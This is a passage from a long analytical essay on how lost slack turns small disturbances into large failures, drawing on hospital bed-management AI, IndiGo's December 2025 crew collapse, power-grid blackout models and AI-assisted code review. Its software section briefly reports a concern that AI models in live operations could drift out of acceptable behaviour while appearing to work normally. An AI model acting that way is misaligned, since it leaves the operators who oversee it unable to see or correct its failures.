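The University of Michigan's hospitals report some of the best results. Gavin's *America doesn't have enough hospital beds. This could help* describes their command centre, which uses an AI tool to place patients. Over two years, adults' total wait for beds fell by 33% and their average stay by 8%. The hospitals compare this to opening 63 more beds. They used the extra capacity to accept 80% of requests to transfer patients from other hospitals, up from 70%. A leader of the work said that the new procedures "let us use every last bed all the time".

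More patients got specialist care, which is a real benefit. But the before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the hospitals made other changes in the same period. The result also fits the law of stretched systems, because the hospitals used at least some of the new capacity as they created it.

Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, compared hospital units that adopted their software with units that had not fully done so. The software predicts each morning which patients in seven Connecticut hospitals will be able to leave within 48 hours. Between early 2021 and early 2023, the average stay rose by 0.22 days in the 15 units that adopted it and by 0.89 days in the 12 comparison units. They estimate the benefit as the difference, 0.67 days, which assumes that stays would otherwise have lengthened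 equally in both groups.

The effect on slack depends on whether the hospital fills the beds that shorter stays free up. Without the software, the average stay in the first group would have been 5.65 days by this estimate, instead of 4.98. If admissions stay the same, the number of occupied beds falls by 12%, so a unit at 95% occupancy drops to 84%. Na and colleagues expect this drop at smaller, quieter hospitals. At large hospitals, where patients are already waiting, they expect new patients to take the beds at once. Occupancy then returns to 95%, and each bed gets a new patient about 13% more often, with more handovers that can run late. They project a gain of $55 million a year if the beds stay empty and $72 million if patients fill them all, so the hospitals have a financial reason to fill them.

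The most thorough evaluation is of Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England whose command centre opened in late 2019. Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, compared its emergency patients with those at nearby hospitals. After adjusting for the pandemic, they estimated that the death rate fell by about 1.3 percentage points both at Bradford and at the nearby hospitals. That estimate depends heavily on the pandemic adjustment, because Bradford's actual death rate rose from 1.5% to 1.7%.

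The researchers found no significant change in safety when they looked for an effect of the technology alone. Readmissions within 72 hours did fall at Bradford while rising at the other hospitals, but Bradford's rate had already dropped from 8.2% to 6.8% during an earlier programme to improve patient flow, and it barely changed when the command centre opened.

In the same team's study of waiting times, *The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality* (2023), emergency patients saw a clinician about 10 minutes sooner once the centre was running, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation grew by 53 minutes. The length of stay didn't clearly change. Neither study measured occupancy.

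The Bradford evaluation can't show whether command centres work, because COVID-19 arrived within months and the comparison site later copied parts of the centre. Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, found that staff considered the centre invaluable during the pandemic. But some front-line staff felt watched and feared unwelcome interventions, and the records on the screens were often out of date. None of these evaluations measured how far a delay in one unit spreads to others, so they don't test Cook and Rasmussen's warning about coupling.

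A bed shown as empty on a screen may also be unusable, because the ward has to accept the patient and have suitable nurses on duty, and staff have to make the move in time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In their model, sharing every bed across the hospital works best if transfers always succeed. If transfers become less reliable when several wards are busy at once, it can be better for each ward to keep some beds for itself. An agreed reserve would give wards some of the protection they now get by hoarding, and managers would still know where the beds were. The model isn't fitted to any particular hospital, so it can't be used to work out how many beds to reserve.

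### How one late flight delays others

Airlines have a similar problem with aircraft and crews, which must finish one flight before they can start the next. Suppose a plane is due to make six flights in a day and the first leaves an hour late. If the schedule has 20 spare minutes at each stop, the next two flights leave 40 and 20 minutes late, the fourth leaves on time, and the delays total two hours. With only 5 spare minutes at each stop, all six flights leave late and the delays total 4 hours 45 minutes.

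Crews spread the delay further because they often change planes during the day. If the pilots of a late flight are due to take over a second plane, that plane has to wait for them, even if it arrived on time.

Limits on working hours can then turn a delay into a missing crew. Suppose pilots may work for 13 hours and a roster plans 12 and a half. A delay of more than 30 minutes makes their last flight illegal. If the airline has reserve pilots at that airport, they can take over. Otherwise it has to cancel the flight, and the plane and crew spend the night in the wrong city and are missing for the next morning's flights.

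*Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network* (2013) tested these links in a computer model based on American flights in 2010. The model included late aircraft, airport congestion, and passenger and crew connections. Of the three, connections were the most effective at spreading congestion through the network. In the real data, the extent of the congestion varied greatly from day to day because the network starts afresh each morning. The quiet hours overnight are therefore also slack, though one night may be too short to recover if many crews are out of place.

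### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo, India's largest airline, carries about two-thirds of the country's domestic passengers and operated about 2,300 flights a day in 2025. In January 2024 the aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced stricter rules to protect pilots from fatigue.

Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA's FDTL Rules* describes the two stages. From 1 July 2025, pilots' weekly rest rose from 36 to 48 hours, which airlines managed without much disruption. From 1 November, the limit on night landings fell from six to two a week, and pilots could work no more than two nights in a row. The official night also became an hour longer, ending at 6 am. The government later told India's parliament that IndiGo had promised full compliance and confirmed it was ready for its winter schedule.

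The longer weekly rest reduced the hours in which a pilot could work by only 9%, from 132 a week to 120. The new limit on night landings was potentially much harder to meet. An airline with 600 night landings a week would have needed at least 100 captains under the old limit and at least 300 under the new one. The airline could have plenty of pilots overall but too few for its night landings. A roster planned up to the old limit would break the new one immediately, even if no pilot had left.

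IndiGo had some warning. According to AirInsight, it cancelled 1,232 flights in November, 755 of them because of crew shortages and duty limits. Those 755 cancellations averaged about 25 a day, or roughly 1% of its schedule.

The network began to fail in the first days of December. In a statement on 3 December, IndiGo blamed minor technology problems, the change to the winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new rules. It said their combined effect could not have been anticipated. IndiGo later told the regulator that late flights had reduced the number of crews available, according to the Indian news agency ANI. On 5 December the airline took what it called the "drastic measure" of "rebooting" its network. It cancelled more than 1,000 flights that day, over half its schedule.

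Cancelling flights in bulk gives an airline time to get planes and crews back into position. The airline probably cancelled some of that day's flights for this reason, so the total number of cancellations overstates how far the delays had spread on their own.

Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, which stranded more than 300,000 passengers. According to Business Standard, cancellations passed 4,200 by 9 December. Other airlines raised their fares, and the government imposed price caps that lasted until March.

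### The regulator's findings and penalties

A four-member committee appointed by the DGCA blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, weak management and deficient software support. Joy reports in *DGCA slaps Rs 22.20 crore fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* that the committee found IndiGo had concentrated on getting the most from its crews, aircraft and network, which "significantly reduced roster buffer margins". Its rosters maximised duty periods and left little time to recover from delays. They also relied more on swapping aircraft between flights and on "dead-heading", in which crews travel as passengers to reach their next flight. Both help an airline fill gaps, but dead-heading also makes a crew's next flight depend on the flight carrying them arriving on time.

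The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, or about $2.45 million. Six violations cost 3 million rupees each. The other 204 million was a daily charge of 3 million rupees for the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February, when the airline was still not complying with the rules. The regulator also cautioned the chief executive, warned other managers and had the head of the operations control centre removed from his post.

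The fine was small for a collapse of this size, at about $980 for each flight cancelled in the worst three days. IndiGo also gave 10,000-rupee vouchers to passengers whose flights it had cancelled or delayed by more than three hours. If 300,000 people received one, the vouchers were worth more than 13 times the fine.

IndiGo also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies reforms to management, staffing, rostering, software and board oversight. The regulator will release the last 100 million only after six months of continued compliance. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only while they last, and the guarantee at least keeps pressure on the airline after the publicity fades.

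### Did lost slack cause the collapse?

IndiGo's own list of causes fits the idea that lost slack turns small disturbances into large failures. Bad weather and minor technical faults are ordinary events for an airline with 2,300 flights a day, and they don't normally force it to cancel half its flights.

The new rules, by contrast, were a large change that affected every pilot, and IndiGo had known about them for nearly two years. It could have hired more pilots or planned fewer night flights. Business Standard reports that the regulator had repeatedly told the airline to prepare. Poor planning therefore explains much of the collapse, although thin rosters left little room for planning errors.

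SpiceJet, a rival subject to the same rules, put on 100 extra flights for stranded passengers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test*. This suggests that IndiGo's rosters were a problem, but doesn't prove they were the only one, because SpiceJet is much smaller and its crews are easier to keep track of. The ministry also ordered an inquiry into the regulator's conduct, so the regulator is not a neutral judge.

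The role of AI isn't established. Large airlines routinely use optimisers to plan crews, and IndiGo may well have done so, but the published findings don't list one as a cause of the thin rosters. "Over-optimisation" describes the airline's goal, which planners could have pursued with a spreadsheet.

Southwest Airlines had an even larger collapse in the United States in December 2022. A winter storm disrupted most American airlines, but Southwest took much longer to recover and cancelled about 16,900 flights, stranding more than two million passengers. The airline said it had planes and crews available but that its scheduling software couldn't match them fast enough. Staff had to do much of the work by hand, and crews waited for hours on the phone to report where they were. Southwest was short of capacity to reorganise its schedule, a kind of slack that counting spare pilots doesn't measure.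 It eventually recovered by cancelling most of its flights for several days, whereas IndiGo cancelled more than half its schedule only on 5 December. The US government's penalty was $140 million, about $8,300 per cancelled flight.

### Spending a safety margin to restore the service

IndiGo's service collapsed, but the duty limits worked as intended, because flights without a rested crew didn't leave. If IndiGo had ignored the limits, it would have carried more passengers, but with more tired pilots at the controls.

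The government then relaxed some of the limits to get the airline flying again. The Week's *How long are rules withdrawn for IndiGo Airlines by DGCA* (2025) reports that the regulator withdrew a ban on counting pilots' leave as their weekly rest. The regulator also suspended the new cap on night landings for IndiGo until 10 February, according to Malay Mail (2025), but kept the 48-hour rest period.

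Lost slack can in this way increase the risk of an accident even when a safety rule has held. The collapse made the rule so disruptive to enforce that the regulator weakened it. India's pilots' association objected, saying the regulator had agreed only days earlier not to grant exemptions for commercial reasons. A smaller airline would probably have had less influence, because its failure would have stranded fewer people.

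The exemptions ended on schedule, but the pressure on costs remains. The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) reports that IndiGo co-founder Rahul Bhatia worries that the rest rules will make Indian airlines less competitive. The airline's share of the domestic market reached a record 66.3% by June 2026.

IndiGo had rebuilt its pilot reserve by January, when it had 2,400 Airbus captains and needed 2,280, and had 2,240 first officers and needed 2,050 (Pune Now, 2026). Each flight needs both, so the limit is the smaller reserve, which is 120 captains, or about 5%. By the square-root rule, that is plenty if pilots fall ill independently. But a new regulation or a week of storms that raised the number of captains needed by 6% would use up the whole reserve.

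## Cascades and the size of accidents: evidence from power grids

IndiGo's collapse was a single event, so it can't show how often thin reserves turn a bad week into a network-wide failure. Losing slack might make failures of every size more common. It might also make the largest ones account for more of the total harm, which would be harder to notice because large failures, unlike small ones, are too rare to track by counting.

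Power grids are a good place to look for the difference, because utilities have for decades reported their large blackouts, which are service collapses.

### How one failure causes others

When a transmission line fails, the power it carried moves to other lines. If those lines have little room, some of them fail too. Suppose that each failure causes λ further failures on average. One initial failure then causes λ failures directly, those cause λ² more, and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total is

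1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

The expected total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Halving the gap between λ and 1 doubles the expected total. The formula has the same form as the one for waiting times. Mathematicians call this model of a cascade a branching process.

The worst cases change more than the average does. Suppose the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events. When λ is 0.5, the chance that one failure grows into 100 or more is about 2 in 100 billion. When λ is 0.9, it is about 1.7%, and those cascades contain about a third of all failures.

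Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, use a simple model to connect λ with slack. It has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load passes 1. Their loads range evenly from some minimum up to 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every other component. λ is therefore the average number of components within 0.0004 of the limit. If the average load is 0.6, the loads range from 0.2 to 1 and λ is 0.5. A disturbance that adds 0.0004 to every load starts the cascade:

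| Average load | λ | Chance that the disturbance causes any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 80% | 1 | 63% |
| 90% | 2 | 86% |

In this model, lost slack makes failures more frequent and much larger. Raising the load from 60% to 90% roughly doubles the chance of at least one failure. At 60%, a cascade usually stops after a handful of failures, but at 90% the disturbance brings down all 1,000 components 80% of the time.

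### What a power-law tail means

When λ is exactly 1, the grid is at its critical point. Below it, cascades die out fairly quickly, and above it, they often spread until little remains to fail. At the critical point itself, cascades come in all sizes, and the chance of one larger than x is roughly

P(size > x) ≈ K × x^(−α)

where K is a constant. Statisticians call this a power law, and α is its exponent. Making x ten times larger divides the chance by 10^α. In the branching model at λ = 1, α is 0.5, so cascades 100 times as large are only ten times as rare. The word "tail" means that the rule holds only for large events. In a real grid it also has to stop somewhere, because no blackout can be larger than the grid.

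More familiar distributions, such as the exponential, have much thinner tails than a power law. Suppose that one blackout in ten affects more than a million customers. If lines failed independently, the tail would be exponential, and only one blackout in ten billion would affect more than 10 million. Under a power law with α = 1, one in a hundred would.

α also determines which sizes of blackout do the most total harm. If harm is proportional to size and α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as common, so blackouts affecting 100,000 to 1 million customers do as much total harm as those affecting 1 million to 10 million. If α is below 1, the largest blackouts do most of the harm. If it is above 1, each tenfold range of sizes does less harm than the range below it.

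Dobson and colleagues collected estimates from several countries. Many are exponents for the probability of a blackout of a particular size, which are one higher than α. After subtracting one from these, the estimates of α are about 0.6 for Sweden and New Zealand, 0.7 for Norway, 0.8 to 0.9 for China and 0.3 to 1.0 for North America. On these figures, large blackouts do at least as much total harm as small ones.

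### A grid that settles near its critical load

Nobody would deliberately build a grid at its critical point, so Dobson and colleagues needed to explain why real grids might end up there. Their model, which Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, describe in detail, repeats these steps for each simulated day:

1. Demand grows by 0.005%, or about 1.8% a year, and also varies at random.
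2. If spare generating capacity has fallen below a set margin, the model enlarges randomly chosen power plants, provided that nearby lines can carry the extra power.
3. A few lines fail at random, as they might in a storm.
4. An optimiser sets the output of each plant, within the limits of the plants and lines and with a heavy penalty for cutting off customers. Like other optimisers, it can run lines right up to their limits.
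5. Each line within 1% of its limit may fail. If any do, the optimiser makes a new plan, which may overload other lines. This continues until no more lines fail.
6. After a blackout, the model raises the limits of the lines that overloaded, by a fixed amount between 1% and 10%.

Growing demand uses up the spare capacity on the lines until blackouts become common, and the upgrades that follow restore some of it. When there is plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, few lines get upgrades and demand uses up the capacity again. In one run, the lines settled at an average load of about 70% of their limits. Although none of the model's rules refers to a critical load, Carreras and colleagues found that the simulated blackouts had practically the same range of sizes as when they fixed demand at the critical point by hand. The sizes also resembled those in 15 years of North American records.

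In this model, the grid's capacity keeps up with demand only through the upgrades that follow blackouts. Suppose each blackout leads engineers to strengthen a tenth of the lines by 1%, which adds 0.1% to total capacity. With demand growing by 1.8% a year, it takes 18 blackouts a year to keep up. If there are fewer, the grid's margin shrinks until blackouts become more frequent.

The United States had about one reported blackout every 13 days between 1984 and 1998. A study in the 1970s had found one every 14 days. The model predicts this steady rate, which is also consistent with engineers having made the grid more reliable. Demand had grown, so the number of blackouts per unit of electricity had probably fallen.

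Growing demand and the wish to make full use of existing lines act as Rasmussen's cost gradient. Upgrades after a blackout act as a counter-gradient, like a safety campaign after an accident. Because every blackout pushes the operating point back, it stays near the critical load instead of drifting on toward the boundary as in Rasmussen's basic model. Growing demand reduces the margin even if nobody cuts anything, much as the growth of Waymo's fleet may have reduced its reserve of remote agents.

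Using power lines more heavily saves money every day, and society has to weigh that saving against the cost of rare large blackouts. So Dobson and colleagues don't assume that operating near the critical load is a mistake.

The model is good evidence that these two pressures would be enough to hold a grid near its critical load, but it is less clear whether they do so in reality. Utilities also strengthen lines after near misses and simulated failures, so they can keep a margin without waiting for blackouts. The simulated grid took about 20,000 days, or 55 years, to settle down, and Carreras and colleagues doubt whether a real one ever does. The model also simulates only overloads, whereas the Iberian blackout of April 2025 spread through excessive voltage.

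### How preventing small blackouts can cause large ones

Dobson and colleagues also simulated operators who were better at handling minor trouble. In these runs, on a standard test network with 118 nodes, overloaded lines did not fail when fewer than ten were overloaded. Small outages became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, large ones were more common than before.

With fewer small blackouts, the simulated utility upgraded fewer lines, and growing demand used more of the remaining capacity. Dobson and colleagues compare this to fighting forest fires. Putting out every small fire lets brush build up, so a fire that does escape has more to burn.

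This result depends on the rule that only blackouts lead to upgrades. A utility that measured the spare capacity on its lines and strengthened them whenever it ran low could prevent small blackouts and still know when upgrades were needed. The same would apply to software that prevents everyday failures, such as Google's Autopilot. If managers wait for those failures before adding capacity, better software could delay the additions, but it need not if they track spare capacity directly.

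Slack added in the wrong place can also make large blackouts a bigger share of the total. Carreras and colleagues varied the spare generating capacity in a network of 94 nodes. Blackouts were rarer with a lot of spare capacity than with little, but they tended to involve many line failures rather than few. The share of blackouts in which more than 15 lines failed rose from about 0.1% to 0.7%.

One possible reason is that a shortage of generation forces the optimiser to cut off some customers, which reduces the load on the lines. With ample generation, the lines carry more power and become the weak point. The extra slack in generation protected the grid against shortages but exposed it to line failures.

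Carreras and colleagues apply these shares to the American rate of one blackout every 13 days. They get one very large blackout every 35 years with little spare generation and one every 5 years with a lot. This calculation keeps the overall rate fixed, although extra generation makes blackouts rarer in their model. If it made them seven times rarer, very large blackouts would be no more frequent than before. However, the total power delivered fell at the highest levels of spare generation, so the extra capacity still did harm in the simulation.

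### Highly optimized tolerance

The engineer John Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson proposed a different source of power laws, which they call highly optimized tolerance. In their theory, large failures result from careful design, because a designer with limited resources uses little of them to protect against events that seem unlikely. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) gives the mathematics.

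Suppose that a planner has a fixed amount R of protection to divide among many possible events. Event i has probability pᵢ and receives protection rᵢ. In a slightly simplified version of their formula, the loss if it happens is rᵢ^(−β), where β measures how well protection works. If β is 1, doubling the protection halves the loss. The planner wants to

minimise Σ pᵢ × rᵢ^(−β), with Σ rᵢ = R

A little more protection against event i reduces the expected loss at a rate of β × pᵢ × rᵢ^(−β−1). In the best plan this rate is the same for every event, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving protection from one to another. Protection is therefore proportional to p^(1/(1+β)). Substituting this into the loss formula and rearranging gives

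p ∝ loss^−(1 + 1/β)

This is a power law. It describes the chance of a loss of a particular size, so α is 1/β.

If β is 1, an event 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and causes ten times the loss. For example, suppose a utility has 110 units of protection and expects a storm every year and a flood every century. The loss from each event is 1,000 divided by the protection against it. The best plan assigns 100 units to storms and 10 to floods. A storm then causes a loss of 10 and a flood a loss of 100, for an average loss of 11 a year. Splitting the protection equally would raise the average to about 18.4.

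If floods actually come every five years, the optimised plan costs 30 a year and the equal split about 22. The optimised plan is better only if floods come less than once a decade. If the planner had never thought of floods, there would be no protection against them, and the formula puts no limit on the loss.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle show the same weakness in a model forest. Sparks land more often in some parts of the forest than in others, and the designer leaves gaps between trees as firebreaks to save as much timber as possible. The best design has many small patches where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. It can save over 90% of the timber. But a single tree in the wrong gap lets a fire through, and if sparks start landing evenly, large fires become more common than small ones.

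Real grids are partly like this. Planners protect them against a list of likely and serious failures. For example, operators hold reserves in case a large power plant is lost. As Dobson and colleagues point out, the cascades that still happen therefore tend to involve rare or unforeseen combinations of failures.

An optimiser doesn't have to produce such large failures, though. In the formula above, one loss of 100 is as bad as 100 losses of 1. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, changed the goal so that the penalty grew faster than the size of the loss. In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 sites, this made very large fires far rarer and ruled out the loss of the whole forest, while the average yield fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%. Newman et al. warn that the drop could be larger in other models, but the result suggests that a planner can avoid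 the worst outcomes with little loss of yield by giving them more weight in the optimiser's goal.

### Can the data choose between the theories?

The two theories imply different ways to make large blackouts less frequent. If a grid organises itself around a critical load, its detailed layout has little effect on the range of blackout sizes, so the way demand growth and upgrades interact has to change. If highly optimized tolerance is right, the layout matters a great deal, and the worst failures come from events that the designers thought unlikely or didn't consider, so better estimates of those risks would help directly.

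A change in the kind of shock could distinguish them. In Carlson and Doyle's comparison, moving the sparks drastically changes the range of fire sizes in a designed forest, but not in a random one at its critical point. An equivalent test on a grid would need records of many large blackouts from before and after such a change.

Both theories predict a power law, so finding one doesn't show which is right. Dobson and colleagues describe how Stubna and Fowler fitted highly optimized tolerance to the same North American records that the critical-load model's results resemble. Stubna and Fowler assumed that a blackout's size is inversely proportional to the local protection, so β and α are both 1. The fit improved when they allowed for some misplaced protection. Carlson and Doyle themselves call the power law the least important feature of their designed systems.

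The value of the exponent is not much more helpful. Two calculations that start from the same idea give different values. Newman and colleagues solved a version of the forest model and got an α of 1.5 for a two-dimensional forest, while Doyle and Carlson's formula gives 0.5, which is close to the figure for real fires. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) finds no accepted physical explanation for the exponent's value in self-organising systems in general.

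The records are also short. At one blackout every 13 days, a 15-year record contains about 420 blackouts. If α is 1, only about four of those will be at least 100 times as large as the smallest, so very few events determine the estimate for the most important part of the curve. Other heavy-tailed distributions, which also make large events much more common than an exponential distribution does, fit records of line failures reasonably well too.

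Estimates of α fall on both sides of 1, depending on the method. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that estimates below 1 come from fitting a single curve to all the data. Methods that concentrate on the largest blackouts give values above 1 for the number of customers affected. If α is 0.6, blackouts in each tenfold size range do about 2.5 times as much total harm as those in the range below, and if α is 1.3, they do half as much. The data therefore strongly support the claim that large blackouts are far more common than they would be if failures were independent, but they don't establish that large blackouts do most of the harm.

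A heavy tail doesn't have to come from cascades. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) found that most outages in its data had random causes, so self-organised cascades alone can't explain the power law in outage durations.

### Do blackouts inherit their sizes from cities?

Nesti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. City populations roughly follow a power law, with a few very large cities and many small ones. When lines fail, the grid can split into islands. An island that contains a large city is likely to be short of power, because part of the city's supply came from elsewhere. The shortage is roughly proportional to the city's population, so blackout sizes also roughly follow a power law. In American data the exponents for city populations and blackout sizes are similar, and the simulations use 1.37 for cities.

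In this theory, by contrast, reducing slack through heavier loading makes large blackouts more frequent but leaves α unchanged, so the largest ones don't become a bigger share of the total. In Nesti and colleagues' formula, the number of large blackouts is proportional to the loading raised to the power α, so reducing the loading from 90% to 70% would prevent about 29% of them if the grid still split in the same way.

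Nesti and colleagues also simulated a year of failures on a model of the German grid. At 90% loading, 90% of blackouts involved only one split, and fewer than 4% involved four or more. This looks unlike a branching process, in which damage builds up through many small steps. But the simulation didn't reproduce the power law. They attribute this to the size of the model, which has fewer than 600 nodes, while their theory requires perhaps 10,000.

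Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, extend the theory to road traffic and other networks that carry flows. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, losses follow a power law because demand does, and that extra capacity generally makes extreme losses less frequent without changing the exponent. But the exponent depends on how costs grow. If the cost of a blackout rose with the square of the city's size, an α of 1.37 for cities would become about 0.69 for costs, and the largest blackouts would cause most of the harm. Janicka and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

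### American blackouts by day and night

A grid carries much less power at night than during the day, while its lines and the cities it serves stay the same, so comparing night and day is a fairly direct way to see the effect of slack. Biswas and Goehring (2018) made this comparison in *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics*, using records of 1,193 unplanned outages in the United States between 2002 and 2016. Each outage affected more than 50,000 customers or cut off more than 300 megawatts.

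| Period | α |
|---|---|
| Day | 1.15 |
| Night | 1.78 |
| Peak summer months | 1.22 |
| Off-peak months | 1.74 |

Outages were less common at night, and those that happened were less likely to be very large. With these exponents, an outage that reaches 50,000 customers has about a 3.2% chance of reaching a million during the day and 0.5% at night. If the power law applies up to 50 million customers and then stops, outages of over a million customers account for about 44% of all affected customers during the day and 9% at night.

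Biswas and Goehring found the same difference between day and night in each of the three regions with the most outages. They also built a simple cascade model in which each component has a random amount of spare capacity. Raising the average load from about 53% to 65% of capacity lowered α from about 1.9 to 0.9, so fairly ordinary differences in slack could produce the pattern.

This is the most direct evidence that less slack makes the largest failures a bigger share of the harm. It also counts against the idea that city sizes alone set the exponent, since city sizes don't change between day and night. However, the weather changes along with load. Thunderstorms are more common in the afternoon, and the summer months in the study, July to October, include most of the Atlantic hurricane season. A hurricane can cut off millions of customers by knocking down local power lines, without any cascade.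 The exponents also vary somewhat with the fitting method, although Biswas and Goehring found the same trend with both methods they tried.

A better comparison would use only outages with similar triggers, such as single equipment failures in calm weather, and measure how far they spread at different loads. If the pattern persisted, weather could not explain it. Public records leave out most small outages, so utilities would have to supply the data.

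Nesti and colleagues doubt that stronger grids are the best protection against large blackouts, and suggest spending more on local generation and storage. The duration of blackouts has a much thinner tail than their size. A battery or generator that lasts through a blackout of ordinary length would protect a factory equally well whether the blackout affects a thousand customers or ten million.

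## Code changes, review and recovery in software operations

A power grid changes slowly, but the engineers who run an online service may release new code many times a day, and any release can break something. AI has made code much easier to write, but the people who review changes and repair the service when it fails still have limited hours. The extra code uses up their spare time, which is the slack in these operations.

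### Hatch's version of Rasmussen's model

Andrew Hatch, who manages reliability engineers at Cisco ThousandEyes, applied Rasmussen's three boundaries to this change in a November 2026 talk at the software conference QCon San Francisco. *Defence at the Boundary of Acceptable Performance* (Hatch, 2024) had already used the model to describe the pressures inside large technology companies.

According to Hatch, engineers can influence how well a service performs, but markets, new technology and executives largely set the limits on cost and workload. AI adds to the pressure because companies want AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to do more of the work while costing less to run, and because many more code changes are reaching the live system. Hatch saw a similar cycle in cloud computing, where rapid adoption led to sprawling systems, then unexpectedly high bills and finally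 cost-cutting, and he expects AI to go through it faster.

Rasmussen thought people couldn't see the safety boundary. Hatch says software engineers are most aware of the boundary of acceptable performance, because monitoring systems alert them to failures, and that they often consider workload too late. Both could be right, since engineers learn from an alert about a failed service that they have crossed the boundary, but not how close they were the day before.

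AI also makes the boundary harder to find. An AI model can respond differently to the same request, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it is for ordinary code. Hatch worries that companies are letting such models help control live systems, which could then drift out of acceptable behaviour while seeming to work normally. The talk's abstract contains no measurements, but a study of one company does.

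### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

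Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. By this estimate, AI had raised output by about 46% by the end of the study. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

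The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

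These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Approving without comment is the easiest way to get through a longer queue, so Rasmussen's effort gradient now affects reviewing more than writing.

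Careful review also slowed. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took roughly 63 hours or more from first draft to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays fell in 2026 because fewer changes went through careful review.

The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier bad change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. He and colleagues didn't count service failures, and they caution that their measures miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

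The revert rate would also be expected to stay flat if human review had been one of several safeguards and the others were still working. AI review may be a good replacement, but its value depends on whether it catches faults the code-writing AI missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of serious faults get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, 30% do and the second reviewer adds nothing. Engineers call such shared misses common-cause failures.

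The company had generous budgets and much new code, which made it an unusually favourable place for AI, so its experience may be better than average. The gain also came with higher costs. Monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and bills like this lead to the cost-cutting Hatch described.

### Why a steady failure rate isn't enough

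If 2% of changes cause a failure, 1,000 changes a month cause 20 failures and 2,000 changes cause 40. A manager who tracks only the percentage would miss the increase. A company that doubles its changes has to halve its failure rate to keep the number of failures the same. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated number of pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold and the number of reverts 1.4-fold. By this measure, the failure rate fell, but the number of failures still rose.

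The total duration of failures can grow even faster. Suppose one team repairs failures around the clock, one at a time, and each repair takes 12 hours on average. With 20 failures a month, the team is busy a third of the time, and by the formula for the clerk's queue, each failure lasts an average of 18 hours, including the wait for the team. With 40 failures, the team is busy two-thirds of the time and each failure lasts an average of 36 hours. In this example, doubling the changes quadruples the total duration of failures, from 360 hours a month to 1,440.

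AI could prevent this by making repairs faster. If it cut the average repair to 6 hours, the team could handle 40 failures with the original total of 360 hours. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at Amazon early on a Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes, an AI agent had written a diagnosis, ruled out other explanations and recommended what to do next. The engineer on call only had to read the diagnosis and decide what to do. Almost 97% of the agent's actions only read data, so they couldn't make the problem worse. This is one success reported by an Amazon team using Amazon's own product, so it doesn't show how much time such agents usually save.

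The best-known research on software delivery comes from DORA, a Google programme that surveys people who build software. Its measures of instability include the share of releases that fail and the share that are unplanned repairs (RedMonk, 2025). Neither share would change if releases and failures doubled together. But in the 2025 results, teams that used more AI reported both more output and more instability, according to cusy's *DORA Report 2025*. If their reports are accurate, failures grew faster than releases.

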